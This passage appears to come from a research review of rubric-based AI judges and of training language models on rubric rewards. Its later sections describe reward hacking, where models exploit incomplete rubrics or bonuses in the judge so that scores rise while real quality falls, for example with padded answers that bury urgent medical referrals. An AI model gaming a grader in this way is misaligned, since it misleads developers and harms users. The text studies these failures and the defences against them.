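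Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) reached much the same conclusion about separate requests in a larger comparison, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They gave several AI judges 5,003 pairs, each consisting of a criterion and a piece of work, from nine human-labeled datasets, including HealthBench. Their main findings were the same whether a language model read one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. For two of the three language models, reading the whole rubric cost a little over half as much as reading one criterion at a time.

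Developers also choose how many levels a verdict can have. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared AI judges' verdicts with human ones using macro F1, a measure of agreement that gives each kind of verdict equal weight, however common it is. The AI judges scored .72 to .76 when the only options were "yes" and "no", and .53 to .57 when "partly" was added. Some of that drop is automatic, because a third option creates more ways to disagree, so it doesn't show that partial credit makes the final scores less accurate.

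### Poor criteria and poor weights

When people were assessed, leaving out the strongest cue did much more harm than weighting the right cues badly. The same should hold for AI judges. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested different criteria and different weights with the same judges. A language model wrote the rubric, and the judge had to pick the better of two answers. The table shows how often the judge was right, in percent, on two benchmarks, JudgeBench and PPE.

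| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | Llama 405B, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 41.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 |
| Written after seeing sample answers | 66.8 | 56.0 | 64.7 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 | 71.2 | 68.2 |
| Refined, weights chosen by a language model | 72.4 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 69.7 |
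| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 64.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 |

To refine a rubric, the model looks at eight sample answers. If more than two of them meet a criterion, it splits the criterion into narrower ones. It then drops near-duplicates and any criterion on which a weak model's answers score higher than a strong model's. On JudgeBench this increased the average number of criteria from about 7 to about 20. The method in the last row of the table gives overlapping criteria less weight, so that an answer doesn't earn the same credit twice.

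Bad criteria reduced accuracy by far the most. Replacing the rubric written from the question alone with a refined, equally weighted one raised accuracy by 12 to 27 percentage points, whereas adjusting the weights added only about 3 or 4. The judges did better with no rubric than with the one written from the question alone. But the rubric written after seeing sample answers was much better, and refining its criteria added only 2 to 7 points. Weights therefore matter almost as much as criteria once the criteria are reasonable. The experiment changed several things about the criteria at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a missing criterion.

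Equal weights may also have a disadvantage here that they didn't have with test scores. Each verdict is only 0 or 1, so two answers can easily tie. If every good point in the chest-pain rubric earned one mark, answers A and B would both get 2. Unequal weights can break such ties. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) set weights by having a language model compare criteria in pairs and decide which mattered more. These weights improved accuracy by up to 5.79% over equal ones, and breaking ties could explain some of that gain.

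Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, give an example of a missing criterion. A user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange. A rubric that a model wrote from a single point of view gave credit for listing all the companies and describing each one. An answer with a few sentences each on Apple and Amazon could pass. The rubric had no criterion for whether the task was feasible and gave no credit for admitting that it wasn't.

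Fu and colleagues had the model write criteria from five perspectives, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 67.8% with one perspective to 74.8% with five. Across models and benchmarks, using five perspectives beat the best alternative by 3 to 16 points. The extra criteria presumably also broke some ties, so better coverage may not explain the whole gain.

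### Learned and expert-written rubrics

When developers fit a scoring rule for AI judges, they usually fit it to predict human judgments of earlier answers. Hong and colleagues also used 200 essays with human scores to fit a formula that turned a judge's checklist verdicts into scores. On new essays, all four judges' agreement with human scores rose to between .68 and .72, from at most .56 without fitting. Some of this gain came from learning how generously people used the scale, though Hong and colleagues report that this doesn't explain all of it. Because the formula was fitted to predict examiners' scores, its usefulness depends on whether those scores are right.

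Criteria can also come from data. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, started with pairs of answers and a record of which answer in each pair was preferred. A language model proposed criteria to explain each choice, checked whether applying them led to the preferred answer, and revised them if it didn't. A program then selected criteria that overlapped as little as possible. A rubric built from 70 pairs raised a small model's accuracy on another benchmark from about 74% to 81%. A reward model of similar size, trained on 26 million pairs, reached 78%. Seventy pairs would be far too few to estimate many weights from scratch, but the language model's training already gave it a good basis for choosing criteria.

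Human-written rubrics have done much better than ones that models wrote without such data. In *RubricBench* (2026), judges without a rubric picked the better answer about 40% of the time, while human-written rubrics raised accuracy to about 85%. On safety questions, judges were 25 to 30% accurate with rubrics they wrote themselves and more than 90% accurate with human rubrics, which stated when a model should refuse. The remaining errors with human rubrics could come from the verdicts or from the rubrics.

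*RubricRAG* (2026) tries a compromise by showing a model human-written rubrics for similar questions before it writes a new one. This improved the model's rubrics, but they still fell short of human ones. Part of the comparison measured agreement with scores from the human rubrics, which favored those rubrics by definition. Neither study compares experts' rubrics with rubrics fitted to preferences. That comparison would be the closest parallel to the tests of fitted and expert-written tools for predicting reoffending.

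Rao and Callison-Burch's data show how learning from people's opinions could go wrong. In one dataset, people had rated answers to questions from a Reddit forum, some written by Reddit users and others by ChatGPT. A baseline that used only the answer's source predicted 68% of the ratings exactly. The AI judges read the answers, but none was significantly more accurate. A rubric fitted to these ratings could look successful by rewarding ChatGPT's style.

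### Consistent judges that share errors

An AI judge can be consistently too strict or too lenient. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three AI judges agreed with human experts on 89 to 98% of the criteria the experts judged unmet, but on only 22 to 49% of those they judged met. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found GPT-4o too lenient. It scored AI-written answers to a Polish professional exam higher than the official committee did, even though it had the criteria and the correct legal analysis.

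Uniform severity wouldn't change the ranking of answers. But if a judge almost never counts one criterion as met, that criterion adds nothing to nearly every score, so it has little effect on the ranking, however large its weight.

Rao and Callison-Burch found that three language models marked essays by learners of English more severely than people did. People put 36% of their ratings in the top two levels, while no model put more than about 4% there. The models matched the human rating exactly 14 to 30% of the time, compared with 51% for a human rater. Nearly half of the human ratings fell midway between two levels, and the researchers rounded these up, which exaggerates the gap.

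Clarifying the criteria on which judges disagree may not remove such errors, because judges can come to agree more without measuring better, as happened with exam marking. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) committed to their hypotheses in advance, then had a model rewrite the criteria on which five AI judges from three companies disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges' agreement with each other rose by .069 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change (−.007). On HealthBench and a set of chatbot replies, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

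Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written explanations. They compared 84 of its most confident errors with the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. But human raters had disagreed about most of these cases, so some of the "errors" may be doubtful human labels.

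The formula for averaging judges implies that a panel could gain little over a single judge. On one set of chatbot answers, kappa averaged .66 between judges and .31 between judges and human labels. If we treat these figures as correlations, the average of even an unlimited number of such judges would correlate with human labels at only .31/√.66, or about .38. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, a panel's median verdict was never significantly more accurate than the best single judge's.

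### Self-preference

Developers often use a model to judge its own answers or those of a closely related model. Pombal and colleagues studied whether judging each criterion separately prevents the judge from favouring those answers. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a test, so they knew the right verdict. For each judge, they counted how often it marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for its own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

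On programming tests, 8 of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its ratio compares small error rates. Its own mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three groups and 0 in the easiest. On simple instructions, only two judges showed clear self-preference.

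HealthBench has no program to check the verdicts, so the researchers compared each judge's verdicts with the majority verdict of five AI judges. After adjustment for each judge's general severity, GPT-5 favored its own answers by about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 4B favored its own by nearly 11. Llama models showed no such preference. Criteria that covered communication or emergency referrals, or that deducted points, were especially prone to this bias. Because the standard was a panel of AI judges, the comparison can't reveal errors that all the judges share.

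Judges showed less self-preference when scoring with rubrics than when choosing between two answers, but about as much as when giving an overall score. They showed slightly more when judging one criterion at a time than when judging the whole rubric at once. A majority vote of five judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The reduction came mainly from including accurate judges and partly from using different model families. Dropping the criteria on which judges disagreed also reduced the bias, but a developer who does this could lose criteria that matter, just as an exam board can gain agreement by dropping marks for argument.

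### Human review of AI scores

Overriding a rule improved decisions about people only when the person doing it knew something valid that the rule had missed. A reviewer checking an AI judge usually reads the same answer the judge did, so any advantage the reviewer has must come from expertise or outside facts. The committee grading the Polish exam probably had such an advantage. The AI judge and the committee gave similar marks for style and language but disagreed about the legal substance, where the AI judge's comments were superficial.

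On HealthBench, a physician's override would often replace one defensible opinion with another. Differences in general leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in physicians' verdicts, so they mostly disagreed about particular cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. Supplying the missing facts might help more than adding reviewers, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, but these two problems accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

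*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compared human reviewers, an AI judge and a "co-pilot" arrangement against auditors' labels. The co-pilot improved on the AI judge mainly by catching more of the cases the auditors had identified, and on the human reviewers mainly by raising fewer false alarms. This suggests people and the AI judge each noticed things the other missed. However, the reviewers, the judge and the auditors' labels all came from the same process for settling disagreements, so the labels weren't an independent standard.

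A second AI judge can also be the reviewer. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated this by keeping Jev's confident verdicts and sending the uncertain ones to a language model. With inexpensive language models, the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers used the test cases to choose the confidence cut-off. The second judge rarely corrected Jev's errors because it tended to be wrong on the same cases.

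Reviewers can save time by concentrating on the criteria where the AI judge does badly. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) tested 103 criteria for student work in economics and medical education. Replacing one human rater with the best AI judge did not lower agreement among the raters on 91 of them. Choosing the best judge makes the result look better, but the test still identifies 12 criteria that need closer attention.

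*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes having the AI judge rate everything and people rate a sample, with more human ratings where the AI's ratings predict them poorly. The simplest version uses a random sample. Suppose an AI judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers as meeting a criterion, and an expert checks 400 of them at random. The expert rejects 32 that the judge accepted and accepts 8 that it rejected, a net difference of 24, or 6% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 74%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 using the expert's 400 verdicts alone. The correction makes the average more accurate by the expert's standard, but it doesn't show which of the other 9,600 verdicts are wrong.

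## Training AI systems on rubric scores

When an AI judge scores a fixed set of answers, its mistakes can make the scores wrong but don't change the answers. If developers train a model on those scores, the mistakes also affect what the model writes next.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe the basic procedure. They trained one copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and another on about 20,000 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and training repeated three steps:

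1. The model wrote 16 answers to a question, which differed because it chooses words partly at random.
2. An AI judge, GPT-4o mini, checked each answer against the rubric. In the simplest version, the reward was the weighted sum divided by the total weight, so it lay between 0 and 1.
3. The training program adjusted the model to make answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

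Suppose a model writes only four answers to the question about chest pain. Answers A and B get 7 and 5 points out of 10, as before, and two others get 2 points each for plain wording. The rewards are .7, .5, .2 and .2, with an average of .4 and a standard deviation of .21. The usual training method computes

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

This gives about +1.4 for A, +0.5 for B and −0.9 for the other two. The program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that A's wording becomes more likely, B's a little more likely, and the rest less likely. Only differences between the answers affect training, so a criterion that all of them meet, or none does, has no effect, however large its weight. A quality the rubric leaves out has no effect either, so training does nothing to preserve it.

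Rare mistakes by the judge matter much more here than with fixed answers. Suppose one answer in 100 contains vague wording that the judge wrongly accepts. With 16 answers per question, about 15% of questions (1 − .99¹⁶) will produce at least one such answer. One pass through 20,000 questions then gives about 3,000 chances to reward the vague wording. Each reward makes the wording more common, so later passes offer more chances.

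If washback works on models as it does in schools, answers should improve at first, because the easiest way to earn points is often to do the task better. Later, rubric scores should keep rising while independent measures of quality stall or fall. The damage should be worst where the criteria are incomplete or reward surface features.

### Rubrics against a single overall score

Rubric rewards often work better than having the judge give each answer an overall score without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. In every row of the table, the judge gave one overall score, but the material it was shown varied.

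| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's when the model had a good answer to work from. But GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and testing, so part of the improvement could come from learning what that judge scores highly. In the main experiments, training on rubric scores also beat training on a single overall score by up to 7%, in relative terms, on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. This gain is smaller but is better evidence, because the right answers don't depend on a judge.

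Other studies also found gains beyond the training score. Shen and colleagues used their refined rubrics as rewards, and the trained models improved on two other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues report that combining rubric rewards for open-ended questions with automatic checks for questions with a right answer works better than either alone. *Autorubric* reports a small gain, from .756 to .795, on expert-checked criteria for following instructions. The answers also became a third shorter, so rubric training doesn't always produce longer answers.

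Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, also used rubrics to extend training beyond tasks that a program can check, such as coding, but the results were more mixed. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared the model they released with the one they had started from. The released model did better on several open-ended benchmarks but worse on two tests of following instructions. The rubrics or some other part of the training may have caused the drop.

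### Rising scores and falling quality

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same answers to HealthBench's harder questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. By step 600, the stronger judge's score had fallen to about 28%, while the training judge's had risen to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

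The stronger judge's scores began to fall while the other judge's kept rising. Harsher grading alone would explain lower scores throughout, but not this decline. The late answers also looked worse. Many consisted of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer ran to the maximum length.

The early improvement that washback predicts doesn't appear on every measure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tested it on two sets of HealthBench criteria. On detailed criteria of the kind used in training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On general criteria written by practising doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, it fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When the researchers repeated the training to track this fall, they found that most of it happened within the first 50 of 300 steps. Told "My baby has a fever", the trained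 model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

Scores on criteria held out from training fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing. This partly fits the prediction about surface features. In medicine, an answer could score much higher by naming a checklist item without explaining it, while in science and writing this made no detectable difference. Science scores still fell, apparently because the rubrics rewarded correct material that nobody had asked for. The writing rubrics also rewarded extra material, and the researchers can't fully explain why writing scores rose.

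It is hard to know exactly what the model exploited in these studies. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead introduced a known flaw by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of itself. The model learned to collect the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478, while its score without the bonus stalled or fell.

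Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. After training with each of the three bonuses it learned to exploit, it scored 44.4, 43.2 and 36.1. Exploitation can therefore cancel part of a real gain without making the model worse than before training, and a developer who compares only the scores before and after could miss it. The model also tended to find a bonus sooner if good answers already had the feature it rewarded, but six runs are too few to establish the pattern.

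All these experiments used fairly small models. The independent measures also came from AI judges, which can share errors with the judge used in training.

### Misled judges and incomplete rubrics

A rising rubric score can be misleading for two reasons. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, as when it accepts "have a doctor see him urgently" as advice to call an ambulance. Or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor, because it has faults the rubric doesn't cover. A better judge would correct only the first problem.

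Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To find verdicts where the training judge had been misled, they took the criteria it had begun to credit since the previous check, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share, by weight, that three leading AI models unanimously rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
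|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | stayed at 15 to 21% | stayed at 19 to 28% |

The rise is more informative than the level, because an erratic judge will produce some wrong new credits even if the model isn't changing. Before training, GPT-4o mini had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical verdicts and had wrongly credited only 10%, so it would have looked usable in a test on fixed answers.

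The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, each about equally common. It accepted answers that met only part of a requirement, inferred things the answer hadn't stated, or accepted passages on roughly the right topic. The stronger judge made the same mistakes in about the same proportions, but only a seventh as many.

Mahmoud and colleagues studied incomplete rubrics by comparing answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 86% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

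A likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, while only about 9% concerned whether statements were true or whether the answer avoided something. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) found that some qualities can decline even when the rubric covers them, because the total keeps rising as long as others gain more. Similarly, the student with ten hours a week gave up argument for knowledge.

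However, the panel's verdicts without a rubric are not a very reliable standard. When two AI judges compared science answers without a rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Mahmoud's three judges at least agreed on the direction of each change. But with the stronger judge, the score of Mahmoud's model on HealthBench's physician-written criteria kept improving to the end of training, although about three-quarters of the weight in HealthBench goes to criteria that also reward including content. Someone who doesn't mind long answers could reasonably call the trained model better, but the loss of factual correctness is harder to excuse.

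### Adding up the points

A weighted sum lets minor points make up for a major omission. In the chest-pain rubric, an answer can earn half the points without mentioning an ambulance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this on the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

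The researchers then trained models on the same criteria but turned the verdicts into a reward in different ways.

| Reward | Doctors' general criteria | Detailed criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria, with no credit unless all in a group are met | 34.9 | 33.8 |
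| One overall score from a judge who has read the list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main problem. Both alternatives to the weighted sum recovered about a third of the loss or slightly more, but still scored far below the untrained model on the doctors' criteria.

Here a holistic score worked better than adding up points, as it also did in Gunjal and colleagues' main experiments. The record on people points the other way, but the parolees and job applicants in it hadn't spent months learning what the formula rewarded. The grouped criteria are also a fixed rule, and they did nearly as well as the holistic score. The results are therefore stronger evidence against letting trivial points offset serious omissions than against fixed rules in general.

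### Defences and their counterparts in education

Developers can change a rubric during training, much as an exam board can change its questions when teachers learn to predict them. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a few permanent criteria and revises the rest using a record of earlier problems. *CARE* (2026) compares the model's answers with excellent ones and adds criteria for whatever is missing. Xia and colleagues use overall preferences between answers to find qualities that the rubric omits, and report generally better answers as a result. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having the judge write new criteria for each pair of answers, based on how they differ. This resembles comparative judgement, though the judge still compares the answers criterion by criterion.

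Criteria added in this way usually come after the model has started to exploit a gap in the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) therefore tries to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

Like ETS's detector for BABEL essays, penalties for known tricks may miss new ones. *CARE* has a separate class of criteria for such penalties. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives each group of criteria a condition that cancels the group's credit, for instance if the answer delays urgent care. Removing these conditions lowered the score on the doctors' criteria from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

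A student who hasn't seen the mark scheme has to guess the criteria. The models in these experiments usually don't see the rubric either, but they adapt to it through the rewards. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, also gives the judge reference material that the model never sees. This may help the judge notice errors, but it doesn't stop the model from adapting to the judge's verdicts.

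Yang and colleagues instead dropped a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step, much as an exam samples a syllabus. In science, the stronger judge's score averaged 57% late in training when they dropped half the criteria, compared with 50% when they used them all. In medicine, it averaged 30% instead of 28%. The scores still declined, but more slowly. When several criteria repeat a requirement, dropping criteria independently usually leaves at least one of them in place. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. Dropping similar criteria together worked better.

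Stopping training at the right time would have helped more than randomly omitting criteria. With no criteria omitted, the best science model reached 67.5% and the best medical model 31%, both higher than the averages late in training with random omission. To know when to stop, a developer needs an independent measure, just as NAEP provides an independent check on state test scores. Mahmoud and colleagues propose comparing how likely the model is to produce the same answers with and without seeing the rubric, which requires no second judge. In their runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the training judge's score kept rising to the end or nearly to the end.

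Experts could also read a sample of answers during training and compare them with the original model's, without knowing which is which. None of the main studies of exploitation described here did this, so the most direct test is still missing. Experts have mostly worked on the rubrics instead. In *RUBAS* (2026), which trains models to act safely, rubrics that people had revised were generally stricter than rubrics written by models, mainly because people tightened loose or vague criteria. Jia and colleagues have experts study failures and rewrite the principles that the judge uses to derive its criteria.

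### How models differ from students

In Gunjal and colleagues' set-up, a model writes about 320,000 answers in one pass through the questions and gets a score for each, while a student might write a few dozen practice essays before an exam. The 50 steps in which most of the medical decline occurred cover about 25,600 answers. Kentucky's gap between its state test and NAEP grew over two years, but a model's quality may fall near the start of a training run, and a developer who checks only at the end would not notice until then.

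Students also have reasons to care about things that no rubric rewards. A medical student may want to be a good doctor, take pride in clear writing or fear getting caught cheating. In these experiments, only habits left over from earlier training protect a quality that the rubric doesn't reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that penalizing a model for moving too far from its original behaviour restored quality only when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning. A model can learn to exploit a rubric without intending to deceive, because its answers vary at random and training reinforces the wrong ones if the judge rewards them.

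Models are easier to study and correct than schools. A developer can save a copy of a model every 20 training steps and go back to the best one. Wang and colleagues could also train the same model with and without a flaw in the reward, so their evidence about cause and effect is much stronger than the school studies'.
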